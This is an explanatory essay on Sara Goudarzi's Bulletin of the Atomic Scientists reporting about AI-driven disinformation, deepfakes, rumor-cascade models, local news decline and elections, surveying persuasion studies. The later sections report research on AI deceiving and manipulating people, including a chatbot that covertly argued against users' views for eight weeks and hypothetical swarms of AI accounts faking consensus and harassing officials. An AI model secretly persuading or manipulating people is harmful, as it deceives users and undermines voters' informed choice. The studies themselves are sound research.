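# Sara Goudarzi's reporting on AI-driven disinformation, deepfakes and threats to elections

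## Goudarzi's work at the Bulletin

Sara Goudarzi is a science journalist who edits coverage of disruptive technologies at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and website known for the Doomsday Clock, its symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Bulletin uses "disruptive technologies" as a heading for artificial intelligence, digital surveillance, social media and other inventions that are changing how people live faster than people have worked out how to respond. Its other main headings are nuclear risk, climate change and biosecurity. One subject Goudarzi has returned to since 2022 is false information: how it spreads, what AI adds to it, and what happens to democracy when voters have fewer reporters to rely on.

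Her journalism has also run in *Scientific American*, *The New York Times* and *National Geographic News*, and she has published a novel, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' author page, *Sara Goudarzi*, which lists her as associate editor. She signs *Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025), a short preface to the magazine's articles on disruptive technology, as Disruptive Technologies Editor. On Bluesky, she invites tips and pitches for that beat, while a colleague, Matt Field, handles biosecurity and health. So a good part of her job is finding and shaping other people's articles, work for which she gets no byline.

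Whether a quotation can be attributed to Goudarzi depends on the type of article it comes from. In an essay or an introduction, the claims are her own. In an interview, she is responsible for the questions and the opening paragraphs, but the answers are the interviewee's. For example, the theory of why some ideas go viral in *From spark to inferno* (Goudarzi, 2025) is that of the physicist Sid Redner, whom she interviewed. Her year-end reviews are a mixture, because she picks articles by other writers and describes them in her own words.

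Writers other than Goudarzi produced much of what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published on AI and elections. Its *artificial intelligence* topic page has Ali Nouri on AI as an issue in the US election of November 2024, Abi Olvera on ways that AI could strengthen democracy, Thomas Gaulkin's interview with a volunteer who used AI in a Pakistani election campaign, and Dawn Stover's interview with Lawrence Norden on election security. Its *large language models* page has Annie Newport and Nina Jankowicz's article on Russian networks that fill the web with propaganda in the hope that chatbots will absorb it. In January 2025 the articles under its *synthetic media* tag were by Yusuf Can and Nate Sharadin.

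### Why a magazine about nuclear weapons covers disinformation

Physicists founded the Bulletin in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to The Nation's *The Doomsday Clock Has Never Been So Close to Midnight*. Its editors cover propaganda and fake videos because false information makes other dangers worse. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the March 2026 issue, Dan Drollette (2026) calls disinformation a "multiplier" of existential threats, meaning threats to the survival of civilization. Drollette writes that trickery is as old as the Trojan horse, but AI now lets people produce realistic fakes too quickly and in too great a volume for anyone to check them in time. Drollette cites the security analyst Herb Lin, who argues that AI could flood a nuclear crisis with disinformation, overload the analysts who have to interpret it and shorten the time leaders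 have to decide. Outside war, Drollette sees a general distrust of evidence and expertise that hinders health care, climate policy, journalism and democracy.

Lin's nuclear scenarios are hypothetical. For a real case, Drollette turns to Polina Sinovets, who argues that in October 2022 Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to push a false claim that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb". She says he wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and so frighten off Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. The example is serious, but it is hard to tell how much the fakery contributed, because other governments would have paid attention to such a claim from the leader of a nuclear-armed state anyway.

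According to GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, Lin had argued in an earlier Bulletin article that online information warfare was itself an existential threat, because it could destroy the respect for logic and truth on which self-government depends. The "multiplier" version is more modest and much easier to defend, since it requires only that people handle a pandemic or a nuclear standoff worse when they cannot agree on what is happening.

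In the essay, Drollette divides the problem into the supply of false information, the demand for it, its distribution and its uptake (whether people take it in), and argues that action on each can improve matters. The division is also useful for reading Goudarzi, since a claim about one of the four can be true while a claim about another is false.

### Five terms

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. An essay in Deseret News uses the word only for honest mistakes, such as when a man out walking his dogs gives a driver directions to Boston and then realizes they were wrong. The broader definition is more practical online, where the same false post may pass from someone who made it up to thousands of people who believe it, and where observers can't see why each person shared it.

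*Disinformation* is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. The dirty-bomb allegation is an example, if Sinovets is right about what Putin was doing.

*Synthetic media* are text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. They need not be deceptive. For example, an illustration that an artist generates with an AI program and labels as AI-generated is still synthetic media.

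A *deepfake* is a piece of synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they never did, or an event that never happened. *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a primer from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), gives the example of a March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to order the army to surrender. A deepfake can also be sound alone. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire primary voters not to vote. CNTI reports that the number of deepfakes online rose tenfold from 2022 to 2023, though the number of people fooled need not have risen at the same rate.

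The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when fakes are known to be common. For example, a politician caught on a real recording can claim that AI made it. In a related case in Gabon, the office of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, released a video to quell rumors about his health. Diálogo Político (2025) recounts that many people doubted the video was authentic, and that their doubts fed political unrest and then an attempted coup by military officers. Nobody in this story used the doubt to escape blame, so it isn't a clean instance of the liar's dividend, but it shows the condition the liar's dividend depends on, which is that people no longer accept an official video as proof.

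These categories only partly overlap. A rumor that someone types by hand is misinformation that involves no AI, and a good deal of Goudarzi's writing concerns false information of this kind.

### Her articles from 2022 to 2026

Eight pieces under Goudarzi's byline deal with false information, AI-made content, technology platforms or elections. A section listing at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists includes other articles by her on disruptive technologies.

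- December 29, 2022: a year-end review in which Goudarzi (2022) recommends four Bulletin articles, one of them on conspiracy theories and one on wartime propaganda.
- September 2023: "Popping the chatbot hype balloon", an essay on how chatbots work and on the human labor and data behind them; in the abstract, Goudarzi (2023) counts the spreading of misinformation among the concrete worries about them.
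- New Year 2024: a review of 2023, the year in which AI took up much of the Bulletin's space, according to the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).
- September 2024: *To protect democratic values, journalism must save itself* (2024), a seven-page essay whose abstract connects the closing of local newspapers with a threat to democracy.
- Late 2024: "Trump's potential impact on emerging and disruptive technologies", on what Donald Trump might mean for the technologies on her beat.
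- October 13, 2025: the interview with Redner, about a mathematical model in which an idea gains or loses strength as it travels.
- December 11, 2025: the introduction to the magazine's articles on disruptive technology, which presents misinformation and AI as connected forces.
- New Year 2026: a review of 2025 that gathers articles on the AI boom and the growing influence of large technology companies, as the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes it.

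Over these years, AI moves from the edge of the misinformation problem to near its center. The 2022 review came out a month after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) familiar to the public. The review mentions the use of artists' work in AI without permission and the possibility that governments might use AI to track women seeking abortions, but the falsehoods it covers came from people, not AI. Goudarzi recommends an article by the journalist Alan C. Miller on conspiratorial thinking, and notes that about two-thirds of Republicans, and a third of Americans overall, suspected fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

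Her other recommendation on the subject was an article about how Russia and China had worked together to persuade new audiences that the United States was to blame for the war in Ukraine. They used paid or friendly influencers, spam services and partnerships with media organizations. Goudarzi wrote that the campaign had succeeded in former Western colonies and other countries of the Global South. She added that the article discusses whether such propaganda changes people's opinions or merely brings out biases they already had. That question predates AI and applies to almost every claim about AI and elections.

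By September 2023, Goudarzi had connected the two subjects. In the abstract of the chatbot essay, she groups misinformation with two other tangible harms, the repetition of existing biases at scale and the harvesting of personal data. She distinguishes these from the "more existential fears" that chatbots will lead to machines with human-like minds. She suggests that readers who know how the systems work, and how much human labor goes into them, can better judge which worries are sound. Her treatment of misinformation as a tangible rather than existential harm contrasts oddly with Lin's view, published in the same magazine, that information warfare is itself existential.

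None of the eight pieces is mainly about deepfakes. The Bulletin's fullest recent treatment of them is *What happens when seeing is no longer believing* (2025), in which Jacob Shapiro and Vestal McIntyre argue that two trends are converging. People increasingly choose content that agrees with them, and anyone can now make convincing records of things that never happened. Shapiro and McIntyre fear for accountability, since citizens who cannot agree on what happened have no basis for judging what their leaders did. Goudarzi focuses more on how information travels and who is left to check it.

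The turn toward technology companies in her latest review also fits a wider project at the magazine. In October 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced *The AI Power Trip*, a year-long series on how the people and organizations building AI are gaining control over government, energy, the military and the channels that inform the public. The Bulletin discloses that the series receives financial support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Readers should know that the funder has a position on the subject, though this doesn't make the articles wrong.

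### The December 2025 introduction

Goudarzi states her own view most clearly in her December 2025 introduction. She begins by calling the printed magazine a disruptive technology in many ways. She writes that inventions from the printing press to the internet have changed and often improved how people live, but that each also brought a risk of harms far greater than its benefits. She thinks misinformation and artificial intelligence, which she calls "distinct but connected forces," have brought society to another such moment.

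Goudarzi describes the connection mostly as one of quantity. Generated text and images have become unavoidable online, and they include new kinds of misinformation that people can more easily distribute at scale. In Drollette's terms, this is a claim about supply and distribution. The claim is reasonable, and CNTI's count of deepfakes is consistent with it. Whether people believe the extra material or vote differently because of it is a question of uptake, which requires different evidence.

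She also covers AI beyond the internet. Companies are using it to automate tasks, and people use assistants in their private lives to plan meals and write college essays. She reports a disagreement about where this leads without trying to settle it. Some people expect AI to reach human-level cognition soon. Others hold that developers cannot get there by scaling up current systems, and that the hype draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Goudarzi quotes Olvera, who wants more varied research into AI's risks and benefits, as saying that nobody is certain how AI will influence the world. She ends with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who calls the experts' lack of agreement about the next decade a "radical uncertainty" on top of the world's other problems.

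Her concern about misinformation does not depend on who wins that argument, because a program can produce thousands of false news stories without having anything like a human mind. The argument matters more for the remedies, because fakes will become harder for anyone to spot by looking at them as the systems improve.

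## How false information spreads

AI can make falsehoods easy to produce, but people still have to pass them on. In *From spark to inferno*, Goudarzi asks the physicist Sid Redner of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, why a few ideas spread widely while most do not. Redner and five co-authors had just published a mathematical model in which a rumor or a joke can gain or lose strength each time somebody repeats it. He talks at length about what is new in the model, but says very little when Goudarzi asks whether it could help against misinformation.

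### The branching model

The older model of spreading is a branching tree. Suppose that everyone who shares a rumor tells two other people, and each of them passes it on with probability 0.4. Each sharer then produces 0.8 new sharers on average. The first person leads to 0.8 others, then 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. The rumor reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sharers, including the first, before it dies out.

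If the probability is 0.6, each sharer produces an average of 1.2 new ones, and in an unlimited population the rumor has a 5 in 9 chance of never dying out. So the tipping point is an average of one new sharer per sharer. Redner told Goudarzi that the tree is a simplification. It has no closed loops, so a rumor you tell a friend can't come back to you through other friends, and this lets physicists solve the equations.

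The branching model gets the sizes of cascades wrong. A *cascade* is all the sharing that follows from one original message. On social media, cascade sizes often follow a power law, which means that the number of cascades of size *s* is roughly proportional to *s* raised to the power −τ. If τ is 2, cascades ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. Branching models produce a power law only at the exact tipping point, where τ is always 3/2. *Self-reinforcing cascades* (Hébert-Dufresne, Lovato and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the interview, cites measurements by other researchers of around 2 in many data sets, 2.3 for reposting and about 4 for trees of replies. It would also be odd for so many kinds of message to be exactly at a tipping point.

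### A story that changes as it travels

Redner gave Goudarzi the example of a forest fire to explain his alternative. You can stand within a few feet of a small fire, but a large one heats the air around it and so spreads more easily. While cycling in New Mexico, he had noticed that one bird landing on a wire sometimes makes twenty fly away, and he tried to model how the disturbance builds up. When he simplified the problem by letting the disturbance move in only one direction along the wire, he realized he was describing a fire in a strong wind. The fire gains intensity as it burns trees, loses it as it jumps a gap, and stops if a gap is too wide. Laurent Hébert-Dufresne, a co-author, then suggested that rumors might work the same way.

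Goudarzi asked whether social media works the same way, with a post less likely to spread if people repeat it exactly than if somebody adds a comment when reposting it. Redner called this "a very good analogy" and compared it to a joke that becomes funnier when someone embellishes it. He also described his own reaction when Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth addressed a hall of silent generals. He first took the silence for military courtesy, but after talk show hosts made fun of the event, he began to wonder whether the generals had meant to show disrespect.

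The rules of the model are short. A story starts with an intensity of 1. Each person it reaches is receptive with probability *p*, and otherwise unreceptive. A receptive person raises the intensity by 1, and an unreceptive person lowers it by 1. A line of transmission ends when the intensity falls to zero or when the last person has nobody to tell. Here is an invented case in which each person tells two others:

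| Person | Heard it from | Receptive? | Intensity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (starts the story) | – | 1 |
| Ben | Ana | yes | 2 |
| Carl | Ana | no | 0, so this line ends |
| Dina | Ben | yes | 3 |
| Eli | Ben | no | 1 |
| Fay | Dina | no | 2 |
| Gus | Dina | no | 2 |

Carl and Eli react in the same way, but only Carl ends his line, because the story was stronger when it reached Eli. If Eli's two contacts are also unreceptive, his line ends with them. Fay and Gus can each still pass the story to an unreceptive person without ending the line. The cascade contains six people so far. If unreceptive people dropped the story, as in the branching model, it would contain only Ana, Ben and Dina.

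This makes large cascades much easier to start. If people have ℓ contacts on average, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues show that a story can spread without end once *p* exceeds

½ × (1 − √(1 − 1/ℓ²)).

With three contacts each, the threshold is about 0.029, compared with 0.333 in the branching model. With two contacts it is about 0.067, so the rumor that died after five sharers, with its probability of 0.4, would be far above it. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that people who don't care for a strong story pass it on anyway. Some do, for instance to mock it, but many just scroll past, and the more of them there are, the less relevant the low threshold is.

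### Why a few cascades become enormous

Below the threshold every cascade eventually dies, but in this model the sizes still follow a power law. This is because size grows exponentially with a story's intensity, while the chance of reaching a high intensity shrinks exponentially. With three contacts per person and *p* = 0.01, for example, the paper's formula shows that a story starting at intensity 1 reaches 1.1 people on average, including the first. The average rises to about 5 people at a starting intensity of 2, about 17 at 3, and about 194 at 5. The power law's exponent τ is about 3.5 at *p* = 0.01 and falls to 2 as *p* approaches the threshold.

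The model can therefore match exponents of 2.3 or 4 without assuming that the world sits at a tipping point, which is an advantage over the branching model. But the match is weak evidence that stories spread this way, since many other processes also produce power laws. The model also doesn't match the data on depth. Its cascades are broad but short, because the chance of a long chain of transmission falls off exponentially. Real cascades have unusual distributions of both size and depth, and Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues say the search for a general model of both remains open.

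Redner told Goudarzi that he knew of no earlier model in which the thing being spread changed, but *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) had already dealt with information that evolves as it moves through a network. Mathematicians had also studied an abstract version of Redner's process and proved that it produces power laws below the threshold.

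### Has anyone tested it?

In her opening paragraphs, Goudarzi writes that the insight could help experts understand misinformation and possibly curb it. Redner was more cautious. When she asked whether this kind of change is responsible for the spread of misinformation, he said he had no answer yet because the model is "purely abstract" and his team had not applied it to real data. She then asked how the idea could help fight misinformation if the data supported it, and he declined to say because he is a theorist and hadn't thought seriously about policy.

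The team's next step, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Going viral* (2025), was a test with data from platforms such as Bluesky, where researchers can tell plain reposts from modified ones. No such test seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Redner went back to fires instead. *Intermittency in Wind-Driven Fires* (Hébert-Dufresne, Kumar and Redner, 2026) simulates trees that grow along a line while lightning strikes at random. A fire that has burned three trees can cross a gap of two empty sites with an intensity of 1 left over, but a gap of three stops it. When lightning is rare, the forest grows dense and a single strike burns everything, while frequent lightning keeps fires small. At rates in between, calm cycles of growth and total destruction alternate with chaotic periods, in which medium-sized fires leave firebreaks that delay the next total burn. The paper does not discuss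 rumors, so it is not evidence that small rumors protect people from big ones.

Hébert-Dufresne told Yale Scientific (*The Physics of Ideas*, 2025) that testing is hard because researchers can't isolate ideas the way they isolate microbes. "We still don't know how things spread," he said. Other groups have studied parts of the question, with mixed results.

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014), the largest study of changing messages, followed thousands of Facebook messages from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste a text to pass it on. In one message about health care, 11% of copies introduced a change. Some wordings helped messages spread, and variants with a challenge like "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who ... will" got about 11 copies on average, compared with 7 for variants overall. But messages that changed more often did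 not get more copies in total. This suggests that Goudarzi's example holds for good edits but not for editing in general, which fits a model in which changes can also weaken a story.

Falsehoods may last longer when they change. Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026), in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, analyzed 446,829 posts about COVID-19 conspiracies on X. They grouped posts that made the same claim, and found that claims whose meaning drifted more were 27% more likely to persist than claims that stayed the same. For example, the story that the virus escaped from a laboratory shifted from Wuhan to Winnipeg and then to Fort Detrick in the United States. It's hard to be sure whether change causes persistence, since a claim that survives longer also has more time to change.

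Endorsing one conspiracy theory may also make a person quicker to endorse others. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026), Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues tracked 7,416 X users as they endorsed up to 15 conspiracy theories early in the pandemic. Right after a first endorsement, a user's rate of taking up another theory was nearly 20 times that of users who had endorsed none. The effect lasted about 17 days after the first theory and about 38 days after the seventh. All the users were sampled through hashtags calling the virus a hoax, so they weren't typical, and some of the increase may reflect an existing inclination to believe such theories. Still, simulations in which users took up each theory independently did not reproduce the pattern.

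Some rumors spread almost unchanged. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) covers election rumors in 2024 on Truth Social, Trump's social network. About nine in ten of the rumor posts it counts were reposts. Among 51,815 users who saw at least one rumor, the share who reposted a given rumor kept rising with the number of times they had seen it. Users who often see a rumor probably also follow people who share their politics, so repetition may not explain all of the increase. But embellishment can't explain much of the spread if nearly everyone passes on the post unchanged.

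### Organized campaigns

All these models begin with one person telling a few others. Goudarzi had heard a very different account in January 2023 from Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Baylor College of Medicine. Their interview, *Viral spread* (Goudarzi, 2023), took place after Twitter had stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation and let banned users return. It is a ninth piece, in addition to the eight listed earlier.

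Hotez dislikes the word "infodemic", the World Health Organization's term for a flood of information that makes trustworthy sources hard to find, as Stanford FSI's *The COVID-19 Infodemic* explains. He told Goudarzi that the word makes falsehoods about vaccines sound like "some random stuff appearing on social media", when the campaign is organized, deliberate and political. He said he could trace the attacks on him to four or five politicians or think-tank commentators. One of them would make a false or exaggerated statement about him, and hundreds of hostile messages would follow, about half of them apparently from bots. He also blamed Fox News, Amazon's rankings of books about vaccines, and foreign governments, especially Russia.

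Hotez's account is partisan, and he says openly that he thinks neutrality is a mistake here. His estimate that 200,000 Americans died because they refused the vaccine doesn't show how many refused because of something they saw online, and he says that many refused out of political loyalty. But his point about organization exposes a gap in the theory. If a television host persuades 100,000 viewers to share the earlier rumor, which produces only 0.8 new sharers per sharer, about 500,000 people will eventually share it, even though it never goes viral in the physicists' sense.

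Goudarzi also described a case closer to Redner's model. Early in the pandemic, she said, researchers debated unreviewed papers on social media, and non-scientists sometimes took one aspect of the discussion and spread something that wasn't necessarily true. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Hotez agreed that the public could see science happening in real time, but thought the benefits of quick publication outweighed the harm.

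### What AI could change

The security analyst Lin argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models can produce enormous volumes of new text and require far less expertise than older methods. Redner and his co-authors did not include AI in their model, so what follows is inference.

Volume alone would have a modest effect. A thousand rumors that each reach five people reach at most 5,000 people in total, and none goes viral. Variation could do more, because someone could use AI to write a hundred versions of a story, test them and promote the best, which would in effect start the story at a higher intensity. In the example above, raising the intensity from 1 to 3 raised the average reach from 1.1 people to 17. AI could also rewrite the story for each new audience, which would raise *p*, and near the threshold a small increase in *p* can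 make a large difference. Researchers are already working on the general technique. *Designed to Spread* (2025) proposes using generative AI to redesign content so that it travels further. Juniper Lovato, one of Redner's co-authors, told Yale Scientific that people who spread misinformation can also use the models that researchers build to fight it.

The effect may be smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Facebook users found catchy wordings without AI in 2009, so AI's advantage is over people who were already good at this. The self-reinforcing model also leaves out competition between stories for attention. People have limited time to read, so if AI multiplies the number of falsehoods, many of them will compete with one another.

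## Elections, public trust and the decline of local news

A false rumor can do more harm where there are no local journalists to check it. In *To protect democratic values, journalism must save itself*, her main article of the 2024 election year, Goudarzi writes about the loss of these journalists. An average of 2.5 local newspapers closed each week in 2023, and she saw the trend continuing in 2024.

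She argues that each closure leaves fewer professional journalists to monitor politicians and voting. Meanwhile, voters have to sort through a great deal of falsehood and propaganda, and many no longer trust journalism. She concludes that democracy is under threat. Her argument applies even without AI, because in a town with no reporter, a rumor about the ballot boxes may go unchecked whether a neighbor or a chatbot made it up.

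The closures have continued at nearly the same pace. According to Bioneers' *When No News is Bad News*, two or more local newspapers go out of business every week, and nearly a third have folded in 20 years. These counts understate the loss because many surviving papers have few reporters left. Waldman (2020) writes that the number of journalists fell by 60% between 2004 and the start of the pandemic, by which time only one in five newspapers had shut.

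Goudarzi describes several remedies for the decline of local news, which are charitable support, laws to protect the industry, and experiments with new business models and organizational structures. She says it is unclear which of these will work, if any, but thinks at least one has to succeed or help something else succeed.

Twenty-two foundations launched a fund called Press Forward in 2023 with an initial $500 million, according to *Confronting the Future of Local News*. Newspapers once got much more help from the post office. Waldman (2026) points to the cheap mailing rates they received for about 150 years from 1792, worth about $50 billion a year in modern dollars, or 100 times Press Forward's initial funding. Public money has a drawback, since reporters who depend on it also have to cover the people who grant it. A postal discount is safer than a grant because it goes to every newspaper,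 so officials don't choose who receives it.

### The Bulletin's election issue

The essay ran in the magazine's September 2024 issue, which was about protecting elections and the information voters rely on. In the same issue, Thomas Gaulkin interviewed Jibran Ilyas, a US-based campaign volunteer who had created an AI-generated message from Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, for Khan's followers in the last days of the national election (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The issue's main example of synthetic media therefore came from a candidate's own side. In an article the Bulletin promoted that October, Abi Olvera expected AI to influence political discourse more subtly than people had first feared.

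In an interview with Dawn Stover, Lawrence Norden explains why it would be so hard to produce a false election result in the United States. About 99% of polling places now have a paper printout of each electronic vote, which officials can use in an audit or recount, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to protect elections and democracy in a critical year* (2024). A fake video can still persuade people to reject the count, even though it can't change the paper record. In another article in the issue, Lawrence Douglas argued that the American system invites attacks on its integrity and has no electoral court to protect it, according to the Bulletin.

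### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

Many people expected AI fakes to do serious damage in 2024. In March, Fortune (2024) reported that anyone with a smartphone could now make convincing fakes, which once took teams of people with time, skill and money.

The best-known American case had come in January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of people got a fake Biden robocall telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's opponents, admitted ordering the calls and said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The calls may have kept some people home, but Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

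Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, collected counts of AI fakes from elections around the world:

| Where | What people counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| United Kingdom | viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | items examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% were deepfakes |
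| United States | election falsehoods logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |

In another count, the International Panel on the Information Environment found only 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation in 50 countries, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

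In Drollette's terms, Simon and Altay think people worried too much about the supply of false stories and not enough about demand and uptake. False stories were never scarce, since someone who wants to show that an election was stolen can put a misleading caption on an old photograph. In South Africa and the United States, tricks of this kind were far more common than AI fakes. Simon and Altay also point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a high-quality one from an ordinary user. Using AI to improve the video can hardly make that user more trustworthy.

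The fake also has to reach people and change their minds, which is hard even for professionals with large budgets. In one experiment that Simon and Altay cite, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers had the AI model GPT-4 write political messages, those tailored to the reader were not measurably more persuasive than the generic ones.

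These counts include only the fakes somebody noticed. They also don't measure influence, since one well-timed fake might matter more than a thousand memes. The most worrying case is Slovakia. Two days before the 2023 election, a fake recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think existing distrust and pro-Russian feeling explain both the result and the clip's popularity. That seems likely, but nobody can know how the election would have gone without the recording.

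They reply more generally that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as results that differed from the polls. This is a good argument against large effects, though they accept that it doesn't rule out subtle ones.

### Doubt as a harm in itself

Deepfakes can make people trust the news less without fooling them. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes found media of all kinds less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. This loss of trust would be very hard to detect in an election result because it doesn't push votes toward any particular candidate.

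Politicians can also dismiss real recordings as fake, even if no deepfake has fooled anyone, and there is limited evidence that they benefit from this "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much, since politicians have always found excuses and their supporters have always accepted them readily. They also expect journalists and forensic experts to expose many false denials. That is more likely to happen with a president, whose recordings many newsrooms will examine, than with a county sheriff, who gets less coverage.

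Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. If so, more fakes could do harm mainly by making people doubt accurate reporting even more. Goudarzi's concern about lost trust in journalism is similar, so evidence that few people believed the fakes doesn't fully address it.

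### How persuasive chatbots have become

Some of the research behind *Don't Panic Yet* has quickly become dated. Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

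Simon and Altay also took comfort from early evidence, much of it from research led by Thomas Costello, that chatbots persuade by providing facts, which would give the truth an advantage. For a newer study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

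*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of AI's persuasive ability so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

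The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win £1,000 prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

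AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' pace and length, it tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Messages with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

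But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To use this advantage, a campaign would probably have to reach people shortly before they voted.

People's attitudes are also easier to change than their votes. In late summer 2024, another team had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

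### Getting people to listen

All these studies paid or recruited people to talk politics with a chatbot, which most voters have no particular reason to do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the subject came up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used this chatbot, which secretly argued against their view on an economic policy. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

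Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is the best evidence yet on the gap between a chatbot's ability to persuade and its actual influence, though the experiment covered only one policy. If the subject rarely came up, the chatbot had few chances to argue. That is realistic for an economic policy, but a company that controlled a popular chatbot could slant its answers on many subjects at once, including who is running for office and how to vote.

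In September 2026, Felix Simon, who co-wrote *Don't Panic Yet*, accepted in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that AI had become very good at persuasion, but still thought this ability might be hard to turn into real-world influence. Campaigns had a chance to use the new models in the US midterm elections that November. Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, noted that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world could now use superhuman persuasion technology, but found no evidence of it working outside studies. It is still too early to be sure, since some of the fullest counts of fakes from 2024 appeared only in mid-2025.

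### Swarms of AI accounts

Someone who can't get voters to debate a chatbot could instead send AI-controlled accounts into the places where voters already talk. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026, warns about groups of such accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Older bots were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. The accounts in a swarm could each write differently and spend months becoming familiar members of an online community.

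The main danger is false consensus. If 40 apparently unconnected people in a county's online groups mention that they no longer trust the election office, a reader may conclude that distrust is normal, even without finding any one of them convincing. A swarm could also test variations of a rumor on real users, or harass a journalist or an official until that person withdrew from public life.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and earlier campaigns are a reason to be cautious about predicting them. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Swarms might reach more people for less money, but they would also have to compete for attention. The experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle whether swarms would cause these harms,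 because a single chatbot arguing a case is very different from a crowd of apparent neighbors who all seem to agree.

### Places without a reporter

Much of the reassuring evidence from 2024 comes from national elections, which get the most coverage. Simon and Altay's argument also depends on voters having a few sources they know and trust. They accept that AI content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", where there is little other information. An election for county commissioner in a place whose newspaper has closed is probably close to a data void. So the finding that fakes had little effect in national campaigns is weaker evidence about the places that worry Goudarzi most.

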